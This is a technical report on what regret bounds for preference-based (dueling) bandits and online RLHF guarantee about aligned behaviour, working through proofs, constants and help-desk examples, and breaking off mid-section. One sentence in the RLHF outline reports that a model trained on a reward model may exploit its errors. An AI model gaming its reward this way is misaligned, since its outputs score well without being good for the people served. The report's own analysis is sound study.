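# What Regret Bounds for Preference-Based Bandits Do and Do Not Promise About Aligned Behavior

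## Learning from comparisons and the meaning of regret

A dueling bandit is a mathematical model of learning from comparisons. In each round, an algorithm offers a person two options and observes which one the person prefers. Over many rounds, it should learn to offer better options. Researchers first studied the model for search engines, and it now underlies much of the theory of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training language models on people's judgments of their answers. Researchers usually measure the algorithm's performance by its regret, the total amount by which its choices fall short of the best choice available. The standard theorem in the field is a regret bound, which is a proof that this total stays below some limit.

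### From payoffs to duels

The dueling bandit problem grew out of the older multi-armed bandit problem, which is named after the slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines, each with its own unknown average payout. Pulling one arm gives a noisy payout from that machine and no information about the others. In *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) describe the learner's resulting dilemma between playing the arms that paid well in the past (exploitation) and trying arms it knows little about, some of which may be better (exploration). An "arm" can be any option a learner might choose, such as an advertisement, a medical treatment or a sentence. The number of rounds the learner plays is the horizon, written T.

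All of this assumes a trustworthy number after every pull, which is often unavailable. Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, encountered this problem with search engines. Nobody knows how to establish that a page of results was worth 5.6 units to the person who searched. Clicks are a poor measure because people tend to click on results near the top of the page, relevant or not. Hilgendorf (2018), in *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments*, describes the experiment that prompted the dueling bandit model. In 2008 Radlinski and colleagues checked a range of absolute usage metrics against the known quality of several ranking methods, and none of the metrics predicted quality reliably. Pairwise comparisons, in which they interleaved the results of two rankings on one page and observed which ranking's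 results drew the clicks, did better.

The same problem is worse for language models, because an essay or a piece of advice has no natural scale. Some developers ask annotators for scores from one to five, but Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that common practice is to train on relative rankings. Even when annotators mark how strongly they prefer one answer, for instance on an eight-point scale, developers have usually reduced the mark to a win or loss before training.

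In each round of a dueling bandit problem, the learner picks two arms, possibly the same arm twice, and observes only whether the first or the second won the duel. It never observes how good either arm was, but its regret depends on the quality of both.

A comparison between two answers contains no information about how good either one is in absolute terms. Lambert points out that the preferred answer only has to be better than the other, and sometimes both are wrong.

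### Writing preferences down

People are inconsistent and differ from one another, so the model treats the outcome of a duel as random. For K arms, Busa-Fekete and colleagues collect the probabilities in a preference matrix, whose entry q(i, j) in row i and column j is the probability that arm i wins a duel against arm j. The two entries for a pair, q(i, j) and q(j, i), add up to one, and an arm in a duel with itself wins half the time. Arm i "beats" arm j if q(i, j) exceeds one half. In the basic setting, these probabilities stay the same in every round, and each duel is independent of those before it.

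A preference matrix can hold almost any pattern, including a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Most of the theory for language models rules this out by assuming the Bradley-Terry model, which goes back to a statistics paper of 1952. Each arm has a hidden score r, and only the difference between two scores matters:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

The function on the right is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, two points about 88% and five points more than 99%. Adding ten points to every score would not change these probabilities, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the scores.

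The assumption saves a great deal of work. Ten arms make 45 distinct pairs, each with a probability of its own to estimate; under Bradley-Terry, nine score differences determine all 45. It also settles which arm is best, namely the one with the highest score. (Without hidden scores "best" has several competing meanings, a matter for a later section.)

Suppose a help desk has three draft replies to a common complaint, A, B and C, with hidden scores 2, 1 and 0. The preference matrix follows from the scores:

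| Probability that the row wins | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

The worst draft still beats the best one about one time in eight, so a learner learns very little from seeing C win once and must repeat its comparisons.

Real complaints differ, and the best reply to one may be useless for another. A contextual dueling bandit allows for this. In the version studied in *Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024), each round starts with a context, which is a description of the situation. The learner then picks two arms for that context and observes the preference between them. The hidden score now depends on both the context and the arm, so the best arm can change from one round to the next.

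This setup extends easily to language models. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats the prompt as the context, two responses to it as the arms, and a person's choice between them as the outcome of the duel. But a prompt has far too many possible responses to try one by one, so the learner has to estimate a function that scores any prompt and response, including those it has never shown to anyone.

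### Regret, counted two ways

Regret compares what the learner chose with what it would have chosen had it known the scores from the start. With two arms in play there is more than one way to count. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, give the two standard definitions. Let a⋆ be the best arm, and let a and b be the arms in the duel. Then for a single round

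average regret = r(a⋆) − (r(a) + r(b)) / 2

weak regret = r(a⋆) − max{r(a), r(b)}

Average regret is the average amount by which the two compared arms fall short of the best arm, a⋆, while weak regret counts only the shortfall of the better of the two. Cumulative regret is the sum over all T rounds. In the contextual version, a⋆ is the best arm for that round's context.

Here is how five rounds with the three drafts might go.

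| Round | Duel | Average regret | Weak regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B and C | 2 − (1 + 0)/2 = 1.5 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| 2 | A and C | 2 − (2 + 0)/2 = 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| 3 | A and B | 2 − (2 + 1)/2 = 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | A and C | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | A and A | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 4 | 1 |

The regret calculation does not use the outcomes of the duels. If the customer in round 2 happened to prefer C, the regret of that round is still 1. The learner cannot calculate its own regret because it does not know the scores. Instead, an analyst works out how large the regret could become under given assumptions. In round 5 the learner offers the best draft, A, twice and incurs no regret, but it also gains no information from comparing A with itself.

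Weak regret never exceeds average regret, as Ben Yahmed and colleagues note, so a bound on average regret also covers weak regret. A bound on weak regret does not cover average regret. If a learner offered A and C in every round from the second onward, its weak regret would stay at 1 while its average regret grew by 1 each round. The right measure depends on how the second option affects people. Hilgendorf recommends weak regret where a good option makes up for a bad one beside it, as it might when someone choosing between two films ignores the worse one. If the two options are answers to a question about a drug dose, the user may act on the bad one, so both should count.

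Names and units for regret vary across papers. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, by Yue, Broder and colleagues, uses "strong regret" for a sum over both arms, while Busa-Fekete and colleagues use the term for a measure based only on the worse arm. Some papers, including *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), leave out the division by two, which gives the five rounds above a regret of 8 instead of 4.

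A more substantial difference is the unit. The founding papers measured regret in probabilities, by how far the best arm's chance of beating each chosen arm exceeds one half. Yue and colleagues connect this to the share of users who would have preferred the best arm to the ones offered. In that unit, and with the division by two, the total regret over the five rounds is about 0.80. A gap in scores is limited only by the range of the scores, but a gap in probability cannot exceed one half, because an arm can do no worse than lose every duel. Regret measured in probabilities is therefore nearly as large for an arm that is slightly but unmistakably worse as for a disastrous one.

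A good learner should have sublinear regret: the cumulative total grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average per round, the total divided by T, goes to zero. Suppose the total after T rounds equals the square root of T. After 100 rounds it stands at 10, or 0.1 per round. After a million rounds it has climbed to 1,000, but the average has dropped to 0.001. The total never stops rising. (How fast it must rise, and how one proves it, is the business of the next section.)

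Papers often describe sublinear regret as a stronger property than its definition supports. Ben Yahmed and colleagues write that a policy with sublinear regret comes to identify the best arm and select it consistently, and Verma and colleagues write that it will eventually recommend only the best arm. But a help-desk learner could offer A twice in every round except rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on through the square numbers, when it offers C twice. Each lapse adds 2 points of regret. In a million rounds there are 1,000 lapses and a total regret of 2,000, an average of 0.002 per round. That average keeps shrinking toward zero, so the regret is sublinear even though the lapses never end. Sublinear regret does guarantee that the fraction of rounds with a sizable shortfall shrinks toward zero.

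### From regret to aligned behavior

RLHF, in Lambert's outline, has three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons of its responses and fit a reward model, usually on the Bradley-Terry assumption, by looking for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Finally they adjust the language model by reinforcement learning so that its responses earn high scores. Maximizing the score alone is risky: the model, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns, may exploit the reward model's errors, which in practice means responses that score well and are not good. Developers therefore subtract a penalty and maximize, on average over prompts,

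expected score − β × KL(new model ‖ reference policy)

The reference policy is the model before preference training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy, and the number β sets how heavily training penalizes that movement. Online RLHF alternates between collecting comparisons and training, so people judge responses from the latest version of the model. This variant of RLHF most resembles a bandit.

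Even then, cumulative regret is not always the relevant quantity. Liu and colleagues distinguish two situations. When a deployed assistant learns from its own users, every response goes to someone who wanted help, so bad responses during learning cause real losses. When paid annotators compare responses in advance, a bad response does little harm beyond using the annotator's time, and the quality of the finished model is what matters. Regret bounds apply most directly to the first case.

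In this report, aligned behavior is conduct that the people whose preferences count would endorse, and this includes not causing irreparable harm. This is a stricter sense than some in the literature, where "alignment" can mean little more than a high score from the reward model or a high rate of wins in comparisons. Lambert observes that RLHF practice aims at performance on particular skills more than at fidelity to particular values. Endorsing an answer is more than picking it in a quick comparison, since a person can prefer a flattering answer in the moment and disown the choice later. Low average regret also doesn't rule out irreparable harm. If an assistant deleted the only copy of a patient's records, a thousand excellent answers afterward would lower its average regret without restoring the records.

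Yue and Joachims explained informally that an algorithm with low regret would eventually find a nearly optimal option and "never show clearly bad results in the process". Their formula for regret adds up how far the chosen options fall short of the best available one in each round, according to an assumed model of preference. This leaves open whether a small total ensures conduct that people would endorse, even in the one round where a mistake cannot be undone.

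## How a regret bound is proved and where each assumption enters

Most proofs of regret bounds for dueling bandits follow the same plan. The algorithm keeps every score function that still fits the answers it has received. The analyst then shows that a round can have high regret only if those functions disagree about the two arms being compared. Such a round also gives the algorithm information, so the total disagreement over all rounds is bounded. Ben Yahmed and colleagues give a recent proof of this kind for an algorithm called GINOP (Generic INformative OPtimism).

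Their setting has no contexts, only a fixed set of arms with hidden scores. They make two assumptions beyond the Bradley-Terry model. The first is realizability, which means that the class F of candidate score functions the learner searches contains the true function r*. As they state it, this assumption also requires stationary preferences, because the same r* must hold in every round. The second is that all scores lie between −S and S.

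### Fitting scores to past duels

After each duel, GINOP adds a penalty to each candidate function's running total. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the candidate assigned to the actual outcome. For example, a candidate that assigns draft A a 73% chance of beating draft B gets a penalty of 0.31 if A wins and 1.31 if A loses. The candidate with the smallest total is the maximum likelihood estimate, written r̂.

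This step assumes that preferences are stationary. The total gives the first duel the same weight as the latest, which makes sense only if the same preference function produced both outcomes. If customers' tastes change halfway through, the old duels still count as evidence for a function that no longer describes their preferences.

### A set that contains the truth

The best-fitting function is almost never exactly right, so GINOP keeps a confidence set containing every function in F whose total penalty exceeds the smallest by at most a tolerance β. If A has won 73 of 100 duels against B, the best-fitting gap between their scores is 0.99. With a tolerance of 2, the set includes every gap from about 0.56 to 1.46. Four times as many duels with the same share of wins would roughly halve the width of that range.

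The tolerance has to be large enough that the true function survives. On average r* has the lowest penalty of all, so a false function can overtake it only by luck. Ben Yahmed and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the set contains r* in every round at once if

β = 5/2 + 60(2S + 1) · log( N(e + log(1 + t)) / δ )

Here t is the round and N measures the size of the class. For a finite class, N is essentially the number of functions. For an infinite class, it is the number of functions needed to approximate all the penalties to within 1/T. In a larger class, some wrong function is more likely to fit the data well by chance, so β grows with N, but only logarithmically.

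Realizability is indispensable here. The confidence set is a subset of F, so it cannot contain r* if F does not, and then none of the later steps goes through. (A later section takes up misspecification.)

The proof also needs bounded rewards at this point. Zhang and colleagues, whose proof uses a similar set, show that if scores lie between −S and S, a single duel changes the difference in penalty between a candidate and the truth by at most 2S. Without such a limit, one upset to which a function assigned almost zero probability could outweigh thousands of ordinary duels, and no tolerance of this kind would be safe.

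### Choosing a pair and bounding one round

For any two arms a and b, let the width ω(a, b) be the largest disagreement within the confidence set about the score difference r(a) − r(b). In the example with A and B it is 0.90. GINOP offers the pair with the highest value of

r̂(a) + r̂(b) + ω(a, b)

The first two terms favor arms with high estimated scores. The third favors pairs whose difference in score is still uncertain. This is a form of what bandit theorists call optimism, which means rating a choice higher when it is more uncertain. Suppose the estimated scores of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, with ω(A, B) = 0.9, ω(A, C) = 2.5 and ω(B, C) = 2. Then A and B total 3.9, A and C total 4.5, and A with itself totals 4, because an arm's difference from itself is known to be zero and so ω(A, A) = 0. GINOP therefore offers A and C. Once ω(A, C) falls below 2, with ω(A, B) still below 1, it offers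 A twice.

This rule leads to a neat inequality: as long as the set contains r*, the average regret of a round is at most ω(a, b) for the pair offered. To see why, note that both r* and r̂ are in the set, so the true gap between the best arm, a⋆, and a exceeds the estimated gap by at most ω(a⋆, a), and likewise for b. Adding the two gaps gives

2 × regret ≤ [r̂(a⋆) − r̂(a)] + [r̂(a⋆) − r̂(b)] + ω(a⋆, a) + ω(a⋆, b)

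GINOP offered a with b rather than a⋆ with b, so r̂(a⋆) − r̂(a) is at most ω(a, b) − ω(a⋆, b). It also could have offered a with a⋆, so r̂(a⋆) − r̂(b) is at most ω(a, b) − ω(a⋆, a). Substituting these bounds cancels every term with a⋆ and leaves 2 × regret ≤ 2ω(a, b), which bounds regret against the best arm without requiring the analyst to know which arm that is.

So in any run where the set contains r*, GINOP offers the same arm twice only if that arm is the best. But the inequality does not serve as a safety limit, because at the start the set contains all of F and the width can be as large as 4S, while the regret of a round can never exceed 2S.

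### Adding up the widths

We still have to show that the widths cannot stay large for long. The eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013, is used to bound how often they are large. A new pair of arms is independent of the earlier pairs if some candidate function is nearly right on all the earlier pairs but clearly wrong on the new one. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every pair is independent of those before it.

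Linear scores are the standard example. Suppose each reply has d measurable features, such as length and reading level, and its score is a weighted sum of them. Duels that vary the features in d different directions determine all the weights, after which few outcomes are surprising. The eluder dimension is therefore about d, up to a logarithmic factor.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues adapt the definition to duels. They measure fit on earlier pairs by the expected excess penalty, and error on the new pair by the squared error in the score difference times the slope of the logistic curve at the true difference. They call the resulting dimension d_σ.

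The first step is to count the rounds with large errors. Any function still in the set has a total expected excess penalty of at most 4β on past duels. If such a function has an error above ε² on a new pair, it must have accumulated more than ε² of penalty on every group of earlier pairs that the new pair depends on. The new pair must therefore depend on fewer than 4β/ε² disjoint groups. But in a long enough list of pairs, some pair must depend on many disjoint groups, because no chain of independent pairs is longer than d_σ. So at most about (4β/ε² + 1) · d_σ rounds have an error above ε².

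The second step uses the count to bound the sum of the errors. Taking square roots returns the errors to the scale of score differences. When they are sorted from largest to smallest, the k-th largest is at most about √(4β·d_σ / k), except for a small number at the top. Since 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√T is less than 2√T, the errors add up to at most roughly 4√(β·d_σ·T), which is where the √T in many regret bounds comes from.

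This step also adds the separate errors together, and the rest of the proof uses only totals. The count limits how many rounds can have an error of a given size, but not when those rounds occur. A large error can occur as late as round 900,000 if that is when the algorithm first tries an unfamiliar kind of arm.

The theorem covers any class F, but it is useful only if d_σ is small. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021) lists the classes for which Russo and Van Roy bounded the original eluder dimension: finite sets of inputs, linear functions, and linear functions passed through a curve whose slope stays away from zero. According to the lecture notes *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), the original dimension is exponential even for a single ReLU neuron. That result does not cover d_σ, but Ben Yahmed and colleagues calculate d_σ only for linear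 and kernel classes. Nobody can yet get a useful bound from the theorem for the reward model of a large language model, which is a large neural network.

### What κ measures

The widths above include a factor for the slope of the logistic curve. This factor does not appear in the regret, and removing it is the hard part of the proof.

Comparisons reveal little where the curve is flat. If A's score exceeds B's by 10, B wins about one duel in 22,000; if the lead is 9, B wins about one in 8,100. It takes thousands of duels to see a single upset, and more to tell these cases apart, whereas a few dozen are usually enough to tell a lead of 0 from a lead of 1. The constant κ captures the worst case as the largest value of 1 divided by the slope, over all pairs of arms. The slope is 1/4 at a gap of zero and shrinks roughly as e^(−gap). Scores in [−S, S] can differ by 2S, so κ can reach about e^(2S),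 which is more than 22,000 for S = 5.

Older proofs treated every comparison as if it were this uninformative. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) studies preferences between whole sequences of actions with linear scores, and multiplies the radius of its confidence set by κ. For linear dueling bandits, Ben Yahmed and colleagues give the earlier rate as κd√T.

Their own proof uses the fact that regret and flatness go together. If both arms in a duel are nearly the best, their scores are nearly equal and the slope is close to 1/4. More exactly, the slope is at least 1/4 minus half the regret of the round. A flat comparison therefore occurs only in a round that already has substantial regret. Working this into the sum produces an inequality with the total regret R on both sides,

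R ≤ A + B√R

which implies R ≤ 2A + 2B². The term A grows with √T and contains no κ. The term B² contains κ but grows with T only through logarithms and the complexity of the class. The resulting theorem, with δ = 1/T², is

R_T = Õ( √( (T/σ̇\*) · log(N/δ) · d_σ ) + κ·Γ_T ),  where Γ_T = Õ( log(N/δ) · d_σ² )

The symbol Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors. σ̇\* is the slope of the sigmoid σ when the best arm is compared with itself, which is always 1/4. For linear scores, the bound becomes d√(T/σ̇\*) + κd³.

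Kernel methods allow curved score functions. Here the bound is γ√T + κγ³, where γ, the maximum information gain, measures the most information T comparisons could provide. Earlier kernel bounds were (γT)^(3/4) and κ²γ√T, though Kayal and colleagues had already removed κ in 2025 with a phased algorithm. For very smooth functions of d inputs, γ is of order log(T)^(d+1). With ten inputs and a million rounds, this factor is about 3.5 × 10¹², although theorists usually treat such factors as harmless.

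Another way of removing κ is disputed. Bakhtiari and Ayoub (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, calculate the dimension only in a small neighborhood of the true function and deal separately with the rounds in which the fitted function lies outside it. Ben Yahmed and colleagues object that the contribution from those rounds has no useful bound. A function inside the neighborhood must be accurate on every arm, but the earlier proof counts only errors on the arms the algorithm plays, and the algorithm may never become accurate about the others. Zhang and colleagues keep the neighborhood but sort the rounds by the error on the pair played, which they can bound. Their proof also depends on counting regret for both arms, because a good answer repeatedly compared with a terrible one has little regret of its own, even though the comparison is still flat.

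### How large the bounds are

With S = 5, ten features and a million rounds, the earlier rate κd√T is about 22,000 × 10 × 1,000 = 2.2 × 10⁸, ignoring constants and logarithms. But regret is at most 10 points per round, so the total cannot exceed 10⁷ however badly the algorithm performs. The bound adds nothing to this limit until T exceeds about 5 × 10⁸.

GINOP's bound is also empty after a million rounds, because its first term is only 20,000 but its κd³ term is 2.2 × 10⁷. It begins to rule out some amounts of regret after about 2.2 million rounds, more than two hundred times sooner than the earlier rate. Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences is statistically as efficient as learning from direct rewards. That is true of the bound's long-run term, which dominates only after about 10¹² rounds in this example.

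The table shows the same calculation for two other linear bounds. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Li, Zhao and Gu, 2024) uses an algorithm that draws two plausible score functions at random and offers the best arm under each.

| Source of the bound | Bound for linear scores | Rounds until it rules anything out |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier rate | κd√T | 5 × 10⁸ |
| Li and colleagues | e^S · d√T | 2 × 10⁴ |
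| Ben Yahmed and colleagues | 2d√T + κd³ | 2.2 × 10⁶ |
| Zhang and colleagues | d√(ST) + κ²d²S² | 6 × 10¹⁰ |

Ben Yahmed and colleagues list the result of Li and colleagues under the earlier rate, but its explicit constant contains e^S, not the much larger e^(2S). Zhang and colleagues have no κ in the term that grows with √T, and pay for it with κ² in the other. (Without the division by two, the most an algorithm can lose in their units is 20 points a round.)

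Dropping constants can make a bound look much smaller than it is, as the second row shows. Li and colleagues state their constants in full. With those constants and a uniform prior (no initial preference among the possible weights), their bound after a million rounds is about 2.3 × 10⁸, and it remains uninformative for about a billion rounds rather than the 20,000 calculated without constants. GINOP's tolerance β contains the factor 60(2S + 1), which is 660 here, so its true figure is also much higher than the table suggests.

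An algorithm can perform well even when its regret bound exceeds the worst possible regret. In Ben Yahmed and colleagues' linear experiments, with 30 arms, S = 2 and 2,000 rounds, GINOP had lower regret than three rival methods. But κ can be about 57 in that setting, so with ten features κd³ is about 57,000, while the worst possible regret is 8,000. The evidence that GINOP performs well there therefore comes only from the simulations. GINOP is also hard to run outside the linear and kernel cases because its rule requires searching over all pairs of arms and all functions in the confidence set.

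### Expected regret and high-probability regret

Regret varies from run to run because people's answers are random and some algorithms also make random choices. A bound in expectation limits the average regret over all possible runs. A high-probability bound limits the regret of a single run with probability at least 1 − δ, and gives no limit in the remaining cases.

GINOP's theorem bounds expected regret, but its proof first establishes a high-probability bound. The confidence argument fails with probability at most 2δ, and a failed run has regret at most 2ST, so failures add at most 4STδ to the expected regret. Setting δ = 1/T² reduces this to 4S/T, or 0.00002 in the example. This choice increases β only slightly, because β depends on δ only through the logarithm of 1/δ.

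A bound on expected regret implies only a weak high-probability bound. An algorithm could be perfect in 999 runs out of 1,000 and lose 10 points in every round of the remaining run. Over a million rounds, its expected regret would be 10,000, which would look excellent. From an expected regret of R alone, one can conclude only that the chance of exceeding 1,000R is at most one in 1,000. A company that deploys a single assistant gets a single run, so the high-probability form is more informative for it. Zhang and colleagues prove their bound in that form, but it limits the total regret of a run, not the regret in any particular round.

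### What a lower bound adds

An upper bound may be large only because the proof is loose, so a lower bound is needed to show how badly every algorithm must sometimes do. Li and colleagues prove one for linear scores when the available arms fill the whole unit ball of feature vectors in every round and T is at least 72d²/S² and at least d. Under these conditions, every algorithm has some score function on which its expected regret is at least a constant times d√T. GINOP's √T term matches this up to logarithms, so no algorithm can do fundamentally better in that setting over the long run. Li and colleagues also cite a 2021 result by Saha that the same limit holds when the learner offers any number of arms at once and sees which one the person likes best.

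Each algorithm has some score function that is hard for it, but most functions may be easier. The limit also depends on the set of arms. *Logistic Bandits with Õ(√(dT)) Regret without Context Diversity Assumptions* (2026), which deals with single arms and yes-or-no rewards, reports a lower bound of order √(dT) when the number of arms is finite, smaller than d√T by a factor of √d. Li and colleagues explain that the two rates are compatible because the finite-arm upper bounds include the logarithm of the number of arms, and their own construction needs a number of arms exponential in d.

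Regret can stop growing if the problem has no near ties. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, assume that every suboptimal response is worse than the best by at least some gap Δ, and prove a bound of order d²/Δ that does not increase with T. But they count only the regret of the first response in each duel. Their algorithm draws the second uniformly at random, so average regret, which counts both, would normally keep growing in proportion to T.

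A lower bound also depends on what information the learner has. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, combine comparisons collected in advance with ones gathered during training. For a class of problems with linear structure, they prove that this takes fewer samples than the lower bounds for either source alone.

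## What regret measures in online RLHF

The bounds in the previous section limit how far the offered arms fall short of the best one. Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, apply this measure to RLHF. Their learner compares two sequences of actions in each round, their regret adds the shortfalls of both, and their bound grows with √T. But much of the recent theory bounds other quantities also called regret, and a learner can have zero regret under one of these definitions while having positive regret under another in every round.

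### A target that includes bad responses

Researchers in this area write the weight of the KL penalty in RLHF as 1/η, so a larger η means a weaker penalty. For a single prompt, the value of a policy π is

J(π) = E_π[r(a)] − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the reference policy, E_π is the average over responses drawn from π, and the KL divergence is the average of log(π(a)/π₀(a)) over the same responses. Let π\* be the policy with the highest value. KL-regularized regret is the sum over all rounds of J(π\*) − J(π), where π is the learner's policy in that round. The comparator is therefore no longer the best response. It is a randomized policy with a known form:

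π\*(a) = π₀(a) · e^(ηr(a)) / Z

Here Z is the average of e^(ηr(a)) under the reference policy, which makes the probabilities add up to one.

This form leads to a simple expression for the regret. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives r(a) = (1/η) · [log(π\*(a)/π₀(a)) + log Z]. After substitution into J, the terms with π₀ cancel and leave

J(π) = (1/η) · log Z − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The last divergence is zero only if π and π\* are identical, so the highest possible value is (1/η) · log Z and

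regret in one round = (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π\*)

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) uses this identity to point out that the measure, despite being called "regret", reaches zero only when the learner has matched every probability in π\*, including those of the bad responses.

Suppose the help desk's reference policy picks each of its three drafts a third of the time, and η is 1. If drafts A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0, π\* sends A 66.5% of the time, B 24.5% and C 9%. A learner that matches π\* has zero KL-regularized regret, although it scores on average 0.42 points less per reply than one that always sends A. Always sending A has a KL-regularized regret of 0.41 per reply, which is more than the 0.31 for choosing a draft at random.

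A stronger penalty makes the target easier to reach and less useful. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026), which studies learning from data collected in advance, warns that when η is small enough, the reference policy may already meet the required accuracy without any data. At η = 0.1, choosing a draft at random adds only 0.03 regret per reply.

### Why greedy sampling has logarithmic regret

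In an ordinary bandit problem, if the best arm loses its first few duels, an algorithm that acts only on its current estimates may stop offering that arm and never correct the mistake. GINOP avoids this through optimism. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that under KL-regularized regret the learner does not need optimism.

In each round, their algorithm draws one response from the current policy and a second from the reference policy, and a person compares them. It fits a score function to all comparisons so far by maximum likelihood, then adopts the policy that would be optimal if that function were true. "Greedy" means that the algorithm takes the estimate at face value; it still samples its responses at random. With high probability, the regret is at most of order

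e^η · d · log(NT/δ)

where d is a version of the eluder dimension and N is the number of candidate functions. The total grows with log T instead of √T. (Wu and colleagues also prove a logarithmic bound for preferences without hidden scores, with a game-like objective of the kind discussed in the next section.)

Two properties of the regularized problem explain the faster rate. The first is that no response's probability falls to zero. Wu and colleagues assume scores between 0 and 1, so any policy of the same form as π\* gives each response between e^(−η) and e^η times its reference probability. The learner therefore keeps sampling responses it currently rates as bad and can correct those ratings if they are wrong.

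Small errors also cause very little regret. If the help desk overestimates A's score by 0.1, its policy shifts slightly toward A and the KL-regularized regret is 0.0011 per reply. Doubling the error to 0.2 raises the regret to 0.0042, about four times as much. In an ordinary bandit, an error of 0.1 can make the learner choose an arm that is 0.1 worse, and doubling the error can double the loss.

Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, use these two facts in a short proof of a regret bound for learners that observe rewards directly. The regret in round t is at most η times the expected squared error of the fitted scores. Because all the policies stay close to the reference policy, data from earlier rounds help predict rewards in later ones, and the squared error falls roughly as e^(2η)/t. Over a million rounds, the terms 1/t add up to about 14.4, while the terms 1/√t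 add up to about 2,000. The bound, of order η · e^(2η) · log T · log(NT/δ), does not contain the eluder dimension, which nobody can usefully calculate for a large reward model. Wang and colleagues also extend the result to learners that observe comparisons.

These bounds still need realizability, and their exponential factors grow quickly with η. At η = 10, e^(2η) is about 4.9 × 10⁸. A later section covers KL-regularized regret when realizability fails. Limiting scores to between 0 and 1 is also restrictive under the Bradley-Terry model, because a response with the highest possible score beats one with the lowest only 73% of the time. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) removes the exponential dependence on η and gives a rate of (log T)² for small η that changes to √T as η grows. Wang and colleagues point out that this result relies on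 an additional assumption about how well the data cover the feature space.

The change of rate comes from the problem itself. In *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study K arms with direct rewards and prove an upper bound of order ηK(log T)² when η is below √(T/K), and of order √(KT), up to logarithms, when it is above. Nearly matching lower bounds show that no algorithm can do much better in either range. With ten arms and a million rounds, the switch comes at η ≈ 316. Ji and colleagues remark that an algorithm with logarithmic KL-regularized regret may not have optimal ordinary regret. In the help-desk example, even π\* has an ordinary regret of 0.42 points per reply, or 420,000 points after a million replies.

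Wu and colleagues also leave the second response in each comparison, which always comes from the untrained reference policy, out of the regret. The regret therefore omits half of the responses people see during learning. This matters little if paid annotators compare the responses, but a lot if users do. In simulations with six possible responses and η = 1, greedy sampling learned about as fast as two optimistic versions of the algorithm but had slightly higher regret.

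### Scoring only the top-ranked response

Kang argues that even logarithmic regret can make greedy methods look slower than they are, because many applications need only the best response and not the whole of π\*. Kang's alternative is temperature-zero regret. Each round, take the response that the fitted scores rank highest, and count how far its true score falls below that of the best response. (The temperature of a language model controls how randomly it samples, and at zero it always takes its top choice.)

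For the same greedy procedure, Kang proves that expected temperature-zero regret is O(1), which means that the total stays below a fixed limit however long the learner runs. Besides realizability, the proof needs two conditions:

- The class of score functions must be compact, so that a finite number of functions approximates all of them to any chosen accuracy. Each function must also vary continuously with the response.
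- There must be a uniform margin. Under every function in the class, and for essentially every prompt, one response must beat all others by at least some fixed amount.

When the best response outscores the others by a margin, the fitted function can rank the wrong response first only if its scores are clearly wrong, and enough comparisons will rule out such a function. The chance that one has not been ruled out after t rounds falls exponentially in t, so the sum of these chances over all rounds is finite.

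The margin condition is hard to accept for a language model because two answers that differ by a comma count as different responses, and if they tie for best, the margin is zero. Kang replies that the condition should apply to separated candidate responses, since people cannot reliably distinguish responses with nearly equal scores. This is reasonable when a system chooses from a short list, but the theorem takes the maximum over every response the reference policy could generate.

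The fixed limit is also enormous. For comparisons between two responses with η = 1 and scores between −5 and 5, Kang's explicit constant contains a factor of e^40, and the bound rules out no possible amount of regret until the learner has played more than 10¹⁹ rounds. Kang's simulations are much more encouraging. With six responses, prompts described by five numbers, and η set to 1, 2 or 3, the regret per round, averaged over 50 runs, fell almost to zero before round 100. But Kang searched through 47 randomly generated problems to find one with a large enough margin, and acknowledges that the fitted class as a whole violates the margin condition.

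Most importantly for aligned behavior, this measure does not score the responses the policy samples. Once the help desk's learner ranks A first, its temperature-zero regret is zero, even though at η = 1 it still sends C to 9% of customers. The bound applies to a system that shows people only its top-ranked response, but the learner in the theorem must keep sampling other responses to collect data.

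### Counting lost comparisons

Another measure goes back to the probabilities of the early dueling bandit papers. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, define preference regret by means of an opponent, a policy that supplies the second response in each comparison. The regret in a round is

P(y\* beats y′) − P(y beats y′)

averaged over prompts and responses, where y\* comes from the best policy, y from the learner and y′ from the opponent. It is the drop in win rate from using the learner instead of the best policy.

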